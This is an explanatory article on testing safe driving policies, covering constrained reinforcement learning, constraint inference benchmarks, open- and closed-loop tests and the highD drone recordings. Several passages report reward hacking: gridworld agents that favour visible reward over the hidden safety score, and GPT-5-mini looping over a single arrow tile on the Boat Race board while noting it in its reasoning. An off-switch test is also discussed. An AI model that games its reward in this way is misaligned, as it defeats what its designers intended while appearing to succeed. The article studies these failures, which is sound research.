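# Testing safe driving policies on recorded traffic: highD, CommonRoad and simpler tasks

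## What a safety test for a driving policy consists of

An automated vehicle's planner chooses its motion based on the road and the other road users. A planner can be a set of hand-written rules or a neural network trained to score highly in simulation or to drive like people. Nobody can tell from a trained network's millions of parameters how it will behave in heavy traffic, so its makers test it. They let it control one vehicle, the ego vehicle, through a collection of scenarios and count what goes wrong. A scenario is a short, fully described traffic situation with a start state and a goal for the ego vehicle.

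Before counting a planner's errors, a researcher has to define an error and decide whether the planner will drive during the test or only propose a plan. The terms for these decisions come mostly from reinforcement learning.

### Policies and how they learn

A learned planner is a policy, which is a rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action. The rule is usually a trained neural network. The standard mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest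 expected total discounted reward.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies to drive a car. Each policy receives 120 readings of the distance to obstacles and 12 of the distance to the road's edges, all within 50 m, plus the car's speed, steering angle and heading and the next ten waypoints of its route. It outputs two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. Its reward at each step is the distance it has covered along the route, minus penalties for pointing the wrong way and for straying from the middle of the lane. Reaching the destination adds 10, and ending the run any other way subtracts 5.

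In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. It acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Nearly all of this training happens in simulators because the policy drives very badly at first.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy examples. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict what the driver did next in a recorded situation. This requires no reward, and no car crashes during training, but small mistakes accumulate when the policy drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cloned policy that strays a little from the expert's path reaches situations that are rare in its training data, makes more errors there, and ends up off the route or in a collision. One remedy is to include examples of recovery in the training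 data, which is why the driving network ChauffeurNet was trained partly on artificially disturbed trajectories.

Learning can also be online or offline. In online learning, the policy generates new experience as it trains, usually by driving in a simulator. In offline learning, it trains only on a fixed set of recordings. Reinforcement learning is normally online, though an offline version uses logged actions and rewards. Behaviour cloning is offline, but some other imitation methods repeatedly run the partly trained policy in a simulator and compare its driving with the expert's. Most methods of constraint inference, which learn an unstated constraint from demonstrations that respect it, do the same. An offline method cannot test what would have happened if a driver had braked a second later, so it can learn this only if some driver in the recordings did so.

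### Constraints and the price of breaking them

A designer who wants the car to keep its distance could subtract points from the reward whenever it follows too closely, but someone then has to choose how many. The policy tailgates if the penalty is too small and may never overtake if it is too large. Kushwaha and colleagues add that a weighted sum of reward and penalty does not guarantee that the policy will respect the limit.

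The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward as it was and adds a second signal, the cost, with a bound d on its expected total:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and c is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and E is the average over all possible runs. A constraint is a condition the policy must respect, such as a speed limit or a minimum gap, and is kept separate from the reward.

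Suppose a car following a truck earns one point of reward per metre of progress and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in which its gap is under 20 m. The gap and the cost per step come from a highway test in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022); the other numbers are invented. If the car closes up and squeezes past, it gains an extra 32 m over a run but spends five steps too close. If it hangs back, it gains nothing extra and incurs no cost. If the expected cost per run may not exceed 2, with no discounting, always squeezing past breaks the bound because its expected cost is 5. Always hanging back is allowed but leaves reward uncollected. The best policy squeezes past with probability 0.4, which gives an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2, exactly the bound. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues note that an optimal policy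 may have to mix actions at random to meet its bounds exactly.

So a policy can satisfy its constraint and still tailgate in 40 percent of its runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a constraint soft, because runs above the bound are acceptable as long as runs below it balance them. A hard constraint sets the bound at the lowest possible cost, usually zero, which no run may exceed. Collision avoidance is the obvious candidate for a condition that must hold at every step. Learning algorithms handle such conditions poorly, so many systems enforce them with a safety layer, a module that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and blocks any it cannot verify as safe.

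For soft constraints, many training algorithms rely on a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. They replace the reward r with r − λc, so that λ acts as the price of one unit of cost, and after each round of training they adjust the price:

λ ← λ + α(C − d), but never below zero

C is the policy's measured expected cost and α is a step size. λ rises while C exceeds the bound and falls while C is below it. In the earlier example of the car behind the truck, with α at 0.5, λ starts at 0. The car squeezes past every time, so C is 5 and λ rises by 1.5 per round. After four rounds λ is 6, and the penalty for five bad steps is 30 points, less than the gain of 32, so the car still squeezes past. After the fifth round λ is 7.5, the penalty is 37.5, and the car hangs back. C is then 0, so λ falls by 1 per round. Two rounds later λ is 5.5, and the gain from tailgating again exceeds the penalty.

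This see-saw also occurs in real training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attributed constraint violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. They damped these by making the multiplier respond to the current size and trend of the cost as well as its accumulated excess. The problem persists. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution keeps the multiplier at zero until the average cost has passed the bound, and that the response can lag further when cost estimates arrive late.

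The method does change behaviour, though. Liu and colleagues trained one highway policy on reward alone and another with the true constraint and a multiplier. The first tended to break the constraint for extra reward, while the second gave up some reward to comply. Testing is needed to determine whether it complies often enough. The usual measure is the violation rate, the share of test runs in which the policy breaks a constraint.

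Zero cost is not always a realistic standard. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assigned a cost of 2 to a crash and 2 to leaving the road. On scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, their expert reference reached its destination every time but still averaged a cost of 0.16 per scenario. Policies trained with five standard constrained-learning algorithms averaged between 1.15 and 2.61. Comparing these policies with the expert is more informative than comparing either with zero.

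### Collisions, constraint violations and traffic-rule violations

People who call a policy "safe" may mean that it did not hit anything, that it respected the researcher's constraint, or that it obeyed the law. A policy can do any one of these in a run without doing the others.

A collision is physical contact, so a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has been in one, even though its planner broke no traffic rule or speed constraint. Some benchmarks therefore count only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving, and generally does not count a collision against the ego vehicle if it was stationary at the moment of contact or was hit from behind by another vehicle. Contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user always counts.

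A constraint violation is a breach of any condition the researcher set. For example, one constraint Liu and colleagues chose is a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) on German highways that they describe as having no speed limit. A policy that drives at 42 m/s on an empty stretch of such a highway violates the constraint, even though it breaks no law and causes no harm in that run.

A traffic-rule violation is a breach of the law that applies on the road, and a test can miss it completely. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on recorded scenes. They shifted plans that followed the route sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speeds the same. In 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.80 m against the direction of traffic. They passed the checks for at-fault collisions and for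 staying on the drivable area, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by about 0.00002. The benchmark's first version computed whether a plan followed the driving direction but gave the result a weight of zero.

A planner that rarely collides may still often break traffic rules. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a closed-loop test of compliance with traffic signs across 29 types of scenario, reports collision rates separately from its overall measure of rule compliance, on which standard planners score only 2.9 to 9.0 percent. A "5 percent failure rate" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says what counts as a failure.

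### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded situation and proposes a plan for the next few seconds. The tester compares the plan with what the human driver did, usually by displacement error, the distance between the planned and recorded positions. In the next situation, the car is where the human drove it, regardless of the policy's plan. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action moves the ego vehicle, so what the policy observes next depends on where the vehicle has ended up.

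A policy with a slight leftward bias might drift 20 cm every second. In an open-loop test with one-second plans, its error never exceeds 20 cm, because each plan starts from the car's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the drift adds up to a metre after five seconds, and the car may soon be in the next lane. An open-loop test also penalises a plan that differs from the human driver's but is just as safe, as Guan and colleagues point out. Open-loop tests are fast and exactly repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating their scores as auxiliary indicators, because the tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other vehicles or recovery.

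*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners with both a displacement error and a closed-loop driving score in the simulator CARLA. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score, 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt had a larger error and the best score, 65.89. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that error predicted the ranking perfectly. With only seven planners, −0.36 is indistinguishable from no relation.

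NAVSIM's score did much better. NAVSIM simulates each plan briefly and checks it for collisions, road departures and progress. Across eight planners, the score's rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores was 0.90. Some planners still ranked differently on the two measures. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. A closed-loop driving score rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding crashes, so a measure that predicts it well does not necessarily measure safety.

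Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. Their results depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a plan into motion. Zhu and colleagues found that a planner that improved under one way of executing its plans could get worse under another. In many closed-loop tests built on recordings, the other vehicles also repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, which is known as log replay.

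### Three kinds of test bed and three views of them

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves step by step towards a goal while avoiding forbidden squares. Liu and colleagues used a 7-by-7 board with four layouts of forbidden squares.

MuJoCo is a physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move under forces. Researchers use it to simulate robots that walk, swim or roll. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives such robots rewards for tasks like reaching a goal or pushing a box, and a separate cost for entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile vase.

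Road scenarios place the ego vehicle on a mapped road among other vehicles, whose motion may be recorded or simulated. For their highway tests, Liu and colleagues cut highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each.

Researchers disagree about which tests can support a claim that a policy is safe. Some favour gridworlds and simulated robots because the experimenter wrote the true constraint and can tell for certain whether a policy respected it, and because the experiments are easy to repeat. Others hold that a driving policy has to be tested on real human traffic, so they turn recordings such as highD into planning problems for CommonRoad, a shared framework for testing motion planners. Advocates of formal verification consider all such scores insufficient. They want a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that an action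 is safe before the vehicle carries it out.

The three camps disagree on four points. The first is who should define safe driving, since a researcher who picks a threshold such as 20 m or 40 m/s is not obviously the right person. The second is whether demonstrations are good enough for a policy to learn from, since both people and trained experts make mistakes. The third is whether other road users in a test should react to the ego vehicle, as they do on a road. The fourth is how much can be concluded from a crash-free result about situations that the test left out.

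## The case for gridworlds and simulated robots

The designer of a gridworld knows the true constraint, so researchers can check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly. They can't do this with recorded human driving, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the drivers followed. A recording of a driver on a German highway shows the distance she kept from the truck ahead, but not how close she would have been willing to get. Liu and colleagues say this is why their benchmark for constraint inference does not use recorded human driving as its expert demonstrations, the example trajectories from which an algorithm learns.

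Researchers who favour simple test beds also make two practical arguments. In a simulation they can change one thing, such as how unpredictably a robot moves, and hold everything else fixed, so they know what caused any change in the result. Simulations are also easy to repeat, which matters because the same algorithm can produce a much better or worse policy when training starts from a different seed, the number that initialises its random choices.

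### Test beds with a known answer

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small boards of at most 10 by 10 squares. On most of them, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 points at the goal. On every board, the agent observes a reward and trains on it. The experimenter also computes a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well the agent does what the designer wanted.

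On one board, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this board and gives the scores for two routes. An agent that takes the direct route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, and earns a reward of 45. Pushing the box sideways takes two more steps and earns 43. The hidden score subtracts 10 for the cornered box, so the direct route scores 35 and the detour still scores 43. An agent that maximises its reward perfectly will therefore take the direct route, even though its hidden score is lower.

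Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on every board, with 20 seeds each and a million steps per seed. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward, but they did poorly on the hidden score where the two scores differed. The averages exclude the worst quarter of the runs, which made them more stable but also made the agents look better. Such failures are easier to interpret because the boards are simple. When an agent pushes the box into a corner, poor perception and an overly difficult task are unlikely explanations.

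Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applying the same idea to robots with continuous movement. As in the later Safety-Gymnasium, the robots earn reward for simple tasks and incur a separate cost for unsafe interactions, by default 1 for each time step in which any occur. The suite has 18 environments with hazards and nine without, so researchers can first check whether an algorithm can do the task at all. The layout changes at the start of every run so that a policy cannot memorise a safe route.

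Before Safety Gym, papers used different environments, which made their methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 environments with three seeds each. They scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scored 1 for both reward and excess cost (the amount by which it exceeded the cost limit). PPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.24 for reward and 0.026 for excess cost. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to respect constraints throughout training, scored 0.78 for reward and 0.59 for excess cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the suite, noted that the success of the Lagrangian methods overturned an earlier result in the field. OpenAI also hoped that governments might one day use such measurements to create safety standards.

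Both test beds have successors. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, continues Safety Gym. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) added repeatable disturbances in *safe-control-gym*, so experimenters can compare how different controllers handle the same simulated disturbance to a robot's controls, sensor readings or mass properties. Researchers still usually try out new algorithms on such suites. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) tests its algorithm on three families of simulated robots before moving to a driving simulator.

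The gridworlds have also been used to test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the boards as text and let language models choose the moves. On the Boat Race board, the agent is supposed to sail around a track and earns 3 points for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. GPT-5-mini fell into such a loop, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

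### How constraint inference works

In Safety Gym, the training algorithm receives the cost directly. A planner meant to keep the same distance as human drivers has no such signal and would have to work out the constraint from examples, as constraint inference attempts to do.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a gridworld in their survey of the field. An expert takes a roundabout route from start to goal. The algorithm starts with no constraints, so its policy takes the straight path. The expert also wanted to reach the goal quickly, so something must have kept it off that path. The algorithm therefore forbids the part of the path that the expert avoided, and the policy finds the best path that respects this constraint. If the new path still differs from the expert's, the algorithm forbids another region, and the two steps repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

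This reasoning only works if the expert's goal is known. Otherwise, the expert might have taken the detour because they preferred the longer route. Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so most methods assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this search on a statistical footing. They used the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that the expert usually, though not always, chooses trajectories with high reward. For a trajectory τ with total reward r(τ), in an environment without randomness, the model gives

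p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z if τ respects the constraints, and 0 if it does not

Z is the sum of exp(r) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities, and the algorithm searches for the constraint that maximizes this likelihood.

Suppose there are only three routes to a goal (the numbers are invented). Route A crosses square X and has a reward of 3, route B crosses square Y and has a reward of 2, and route C goes around the edge and has a reward of 1. The expert always takes C. With no constraint, the model gives C a probability of e¹ / (e³ + e² + e¹), or 0.09, so the expert's behaviour is very unlikely under the model. Forbidding only Y raises the probability of C to 0.12, and forbidding only X raises it to 0.27. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that increases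 the likelihood most, so it would forbid X first. It would then forbid Y, which would raise the probability of C to 1.

Suppose the algorithm also forbids a square in a far corner that none of the three routes crosses. The probability of C is still 1. The demonstrations contain no evidence against this constraint, so only a stated preference for small constraint sets can exclude it.

Listing forbidden squares is impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Later methods therefore train a neural network φ(s, a), which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible action a is in state s. To improve the network, they follow the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction of change that increases it fastest:

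∇ log p = Σ ∇ log φ (over the N demonstrations) − N × the average of ∇ log φ (over the policy's own trajectories)

Here log φ means the sum of log φ over all steps of a trajectory. The first term makes the expert's actions look more permissible, and the second makes the policy's actions look less permissible. The terms cancel where the policy and the expert behave alike. After each update, the policy trains again with 1 − φ as its cost, and training ends when its behaviour matches the expert's.

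### The four algorithms and how Liu and colleagues compared them

Liu and colleagues compared four algorithms in their benchmark, all of which alternate between the policy and the constraint model.

Generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) trains a network ζ whose output should be 1 for permitted behaviour and 0 for forbidden behaviour, and adds log ζ to the reward. An output of 0.5 subtracts about 0.7 from the reward, and an output of 0.001 subtracts about 6.9. The penalty grows without limit as ζ approaches 0. GACL does not need a Lagrange multiplier.

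Binary classifier constraint learning (BC2L) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy under the constraint the classifier has learned. It does not use the maximum-entropy model.

Maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL) does use it. MECL uses the network φ to extend Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous states and actions, and it also trains its policy with a multiplier.

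Liu and colleagues propose variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). It starts from the same likelihood as MECL but learns a probability distribution for each value of φ instead of a single estimate. The network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. If both parameters are 1, every value is equally likely, which means the data have not narrowed down φ. If they are 18 and 2, the values cluster around 0.9 and the action is probably fine. The policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, so uncertainty makes it more cautious.

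Liu and colleagues wrote a constraint into each environment so that they would know the correct answer, and trained an expert with access to that constraint. They recorded the expert's runs and threw out any in which it broke the constraint, except in a separate experiment on flawed demonstrations. The four algorithms received the demonstrations and the reward but not the constraint.

Liu and colleagues scored the resulting policies by violation rate and by feasible reward, the reward a policy collects before it breaks any constraint. A robot that stands still breaks no constraints, but its feasible reward is low.

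### Right behaviour from the wrong constraint

On the 7-by-7 gridworld, Liu and colleagues could also compare the inferred constraint with the true one, by mapping the forbidden squares in each layout. BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, but their maps differed greatly from the true ones and in most settings contained too many forbidden squares. The term in MECL and VICRL that favours small constraint sets had little effect.

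This error does not show up in the violation rate or the feasible reward, because a policy that follows the expert's route breaks no constraint and earns the expert's reward whether the algorithm has marked five squares or 25. Finding the extra squares requires comparing the algorithm's map with the designer's own, and no such map exists for human drivers.

The error matters when the agent gets a new start or goal, because an oversized constraint may rule out allowed routes. A planner that infers a minimum gap of 60 m from drivers whose real limit was 20 m might match them on an open highway but never merge into dense traffic.

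Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inferred constraints can also be too large because they include states in which failure has become inevitable, as well as the failure set, the states in which the agent has already failed. Safety engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. For a car in a forest, the failure set is where the trees are. The tube also includes every combination of position and speed from which the driver can no longer avoid a tree.

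A good driver never enters the failure set or the tube. Qadri and colleagues proved that the best policies are exactly the same whether an expert avoids only the failure set or the whole tube, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which one the expert is avoiding. Qadri and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of constraint inference recovers the tube.

The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. If neither can swerve, the inferred danger zone in front of the same tree is twice as long for the second car. A constraint learned from the first car's driver would let the second car hit the tree. This is why Qadri and colleagues warn against simply moving a learned constraint from one system to another.

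Their result probably does not explain the maps on the 7-by-7 board. If its moves always succeed, an agent that can turn at every square is not bound to fail until it steps on a forbidden one, so the tube and the failure set are the same. The far-corner problem from the three-route example is a more likely cause.

### Results on five simulated robots

For their robot tests, Liu and colleagues added an invisible barrier to five MuJoCo tasks. The two-legged half-cheetah and walker and the four-legged ant may not move back past −3 on the x-axis, and the three-segment swimmer may not move forward past 0.5. In the fifth task, a cart balances a pole and earns up to ten times as much per step on the left as on the right. It earns the full reward from −0.01 leftward, but the barrier is at −0.015, so the strip where it can safely earn the full reward is only 0.005 units wide.

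Liu and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment. They wanted barriers that an agent has a reason to cross, because a constraint that agents have no reason to break can't be used to tell a good algorithm from a bad one. They checked this as they had on the highway, by comparing an agent trained on reward alone with one trained with the true constraint, and found much the same pattern.

The violation rates of the four algorithms were as follows:

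| Algorithm | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

No algorithm did best on every task. VICRL never crossed the barrier with the half-cheetah but crossed it in 59 percent of runs with the swimmer. GACL has the lowest crossing rate, or shares it, in four of the five tasks, but Liu and colleagues conclude that VICRL generally performs better than the others because of the feasible rewards, where VICRL earned the most with the half-cheetah, the ant and the pendulum. With the walker, GACL earned only 28 points, against 127 for MECL and 93 for VICRL. The walker's reward depends on the distance it covers, and a robot that hardly moves will not reach a barrier three units away. GACL beat the other three on both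 measures only with the swimmer.

The results varied widely between seeds. With the swimmer, VICRL's 59 percent and GACL's 42 percent each have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With five seeds, each average is uncertain by about 10 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be luck. Liu and colleagues marked it as statistically significant, but they compared runs of policies from one seed at a time and then averaged the results, which leaves out most of the variation between seeds.

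A high violation rate also does not prove that the algorithm inferred the wrong constraint, since a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier may violate even the true one. Liu and colleagues know the true constraint, so they can train a policy on it directly and measure how often it still violates that constraint. This check is impossible when only the drivers know the constraint.

### Adding noise to the robots' movements

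Real vehicles do not respond to a command exactly the same way every time. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robot's state after each step, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and changed nothing else in the experiment. The algorithms generally handled the noise until its standard deviation reached about 0.1.

MECL and BC2L broke the constraint less often with moderate noise than without it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stricter constraint models, since the noise led the algorithms to forbid more. On the gridworld, an oversized constraint counted as an error because the true map was available for comparison, but in a test that reports only violations, the same tendency looks like an improvement.

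### What the tests cost

Liu and colleagues needed 2 to 4 hours for each training run in the robot tasks and 10 to 12 hours in the highway tasks of the same benchmark, on machines with 12 GB of graphics memory. They used five seeds for each robot task and three for each highway task. Testing four algorithms on five robot tasks therefore takes 100 runs and 200 to 400 hours. Testing the same algorithms on two highway tasks, each with a single constraint, takes only 24 runs but 240 to 288 hours.

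Extra seeds make the averages more reliable. VICRL's results with the swimmer have a standard deviation of 23 points, so an average over three seeds is uncertain by about 13 points and an average over 20 seeds by about 5. Running 20 seeds on the highway would take at least 200 hours for each algorithm and task.

Simulated trajectories are easy to generate, so other researchers have tested on a larger scale. *ILCL* (2025), a study of constraints that unfold over time, generated 1,000 trajectories for each policy, or 10,000 for the task with ten seeds. It measured violations of a known constraint in both the training environment and new ones, which directly tests whether what the algorithm learned still holds in a different environment.

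### Do the results say anything about roads?

Critics object that these tasks are too small and too artificial. Liu and colleagues themselves write that performance on gridworlds is hard to generalise to applications with many continuous variables. But size alone is a weak objection to the robot tasks, because the ant's policy receives 113 numbers at each step, while the policy in the highway tasks receives 76.

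The artificial constraints are a more serious problem. A barrier at −3 stays there whatever the robot does. In real driving, the limit can change. Liu and colleagues' survey gives the example of a driver merging onto a highway, who can accept a small gap in slow, dense traffic but needs a larger one at high speed or in bad weather. Finding a fixed barrier does not show that an algorithm can find a limit that changes with the conditions. The gap on a highway also depends on what another driver does next, which a fixed barrier does not test.

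Simulation also hides a risk of online constraint inference. The half-trained policy may try forbidden actions, which is harmless for a simulated cheetah. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, consider such exploration unacceptable where safety is critical. Their method learns a model of how the system moves from safe demonstrations, then uses it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher reward, which the robot never has to carry out. If the expert passed up a better trajectory, the method treats that as evidence that something along it is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues still evaluated the method in simulation.

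There is little evidence that success on simple tasks carries over to driving. On the MuJoCo robots, Hazra and colleagues' algorithm earned better returns than competing algorithms while keeping to the speed limits. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, a multi-vehicle version earned a collective reward only comparable to that of two existing methods, and the comparison did not report constraint violations separately.

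Leike and colleagues propose their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is far more complicated. On this view, failing a gridworld test is a reason to doubt that a method will work on roads, although passing proves little.

The argument is sound for failures caused by the method itself, such as an algorithm that systematically forbids too much, but weaker for failures caused by some peculiarity of the task. GACL crossed the barrier in every pendulum run, yet it had the lowest violation rates of the four algorithms in both highway tasks. It still drove poorly there because it left the road more often than the others, but someone judging it by the pendulum result would have expected frequent violations instead.

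Simple tasks make it easier to see why a model fails. Çağatan and Zhao suspected that some language models did badly on Boat Race because nobody had told them what the task was. When they explicitly told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps and changed nothing else, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before each move had scored 48 without the instruction, so the missing instruction explained only part of the failure.

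On a board that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, the reasoning model got close to the maximum hidden score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose, so the score was not evidence that the model would accept being switched off.

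## How highway recordings become driving tests

Unlike the fixed barriers in the robot tasks, the gap drivers leave on a highway changes with the traffic. Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019), in *Highway traffic data*, measured this change in highD, the drone recordings from which Liu and colleagues took their highway scenarios. They used time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed, so a car driving 30 m behind a truck at 30 m/s has a headway of 1 s. Drivers followed more closely when a lane carried more vehicles per hour. The correlation between this flow and the average of the drivers' smallest headways was −0.94.

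Researchers test planners on recordings to expose them to real driving behaviour. Anyone who programs simulated drivers has to guess how closely they follow and how abruptly they cut in. The highD recordings contain 850 cut-ins, after which the following vehicle had a headway of about 0.1 to 4 s, most often around 1 s. At 30 m/s, a headway of 0.1 s is a gap of 3 m, which a designer might not think to include. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the recordings, recommends using such statistics to select and weight test scenarios.

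### From drone video to trajectories

People may drive differently when they know someone is measuring them. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the driver of an instrumented car knows about the recording, and that other drivers may recognise the car by its sensors. Drivers may also mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras. A drone at 100 m or higher is hardly visible from a passing car. It also films every lane from above, so a truck cannot block its view of the car beside it. But drones need flight permission, calm weather and daylight, while an instrumented car can record almost anywhere.

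In 2017 and 2018, the team flew a consumer quadcopter beside highways around Cologne and filmed in 4K at 25 frames per second. Each frame showed about 420 m of highway, and each pixel covered about 10 by 10 cm. Because a hovering drone drifts and turns slightly, the software began by aligning the background of every frame with that of the first.

A neural network then classified each pixel as part of a vehicle or not, and the software drew a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels. The team had trained the network on about 3,000 hand-labelled image patches, plus copies they had flipped, added noise to or changed the contrast of. They also looked for vehicles whose box changed size sharply from one frame to the next, labelled these by hand and trained the network again. On a separate set of images, the network found about 99 percent of the vehicles, and 2 percent of its detections were false.

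The network processed each frame separately, so a tracking program linked the boxes into trajectories by matching boxes that were close together in successive frames. When a traffic sign briefly hid a vehicle, the program predicted the vehicle's movement until it reappeared. Consistency checks removed the false detections.

The last step was smoothing, which matters because small errors in position become large errors in speed. A car at a steady 30 m/s moves 1.2 m between frames. If the software places it 10 cm too far forward in one frame, its speed appears to be 32.5 m/s before that frame and 27.5 m/s after it. The car seems to brake at 125 m/s², more than ten times as hard as a real car can. Smoothing avoids such jumps by estimating each position from all the detections of the vehicle, earlier and later, and assuming that its acceleration changes little between frames.

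The published files give the position, speed, acceleration and lane of every vehicle in every frame. They also list each vehicle's neighbours, time headway and time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a car driving at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a truck driving at 25 m/s, has a time to collision of 6 s. The team marked the lanes, signs and speed limits by hand.

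### What the recordings cover

highD consists of 60 recordings from six sites, 16.5 hours in total. They show 110,000 vehicles, which together drove about 45,000 km. Drivers changed lanes more than 11,000 times, but only 5,600 of these lane changes begin and end within the picture.

The median vehicle is in view for 13.6 s, about the time a car at 30 m/s takes to cover 420 m. That is long enough to show a cut-in but too short to show, for example, whether a driver loses patience after two minutes behind a truck. The team filmed only on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm, so highD scenarios don't test a planner in the dark or in rain. Researchers use the recordings despite these limits, for example in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026).

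Of highD's 60 recordings, 37 come from just one of the six sites, according to Wang and Gao's *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset* (2025). *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (2021) reports that only three recordings show a section where vehicles merge onto the highway, and it excluded them because there were too few to analyse. Two sister datasets cover other kinds of road. inD has 10 hours of traffic at four German intersections, with more than 11,500 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians (*The inD Dataset*, 2019). exiD has more than 16 hours from seven sites at highway entries and exits, according to Tactics2D's software documentation page *exiD (LevelX)*.

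Kruber and colleagues list a speed limit of 120 km/h at the most-filmed site, 130 km/h at another, and none at the other four. At the most-filmed site, a policy driving at 38 m/s (137 km/h) would therefore satisfy Liu and colleagues' speed constraint of 40 m/s but exceed the legal limit by 17 km/h.

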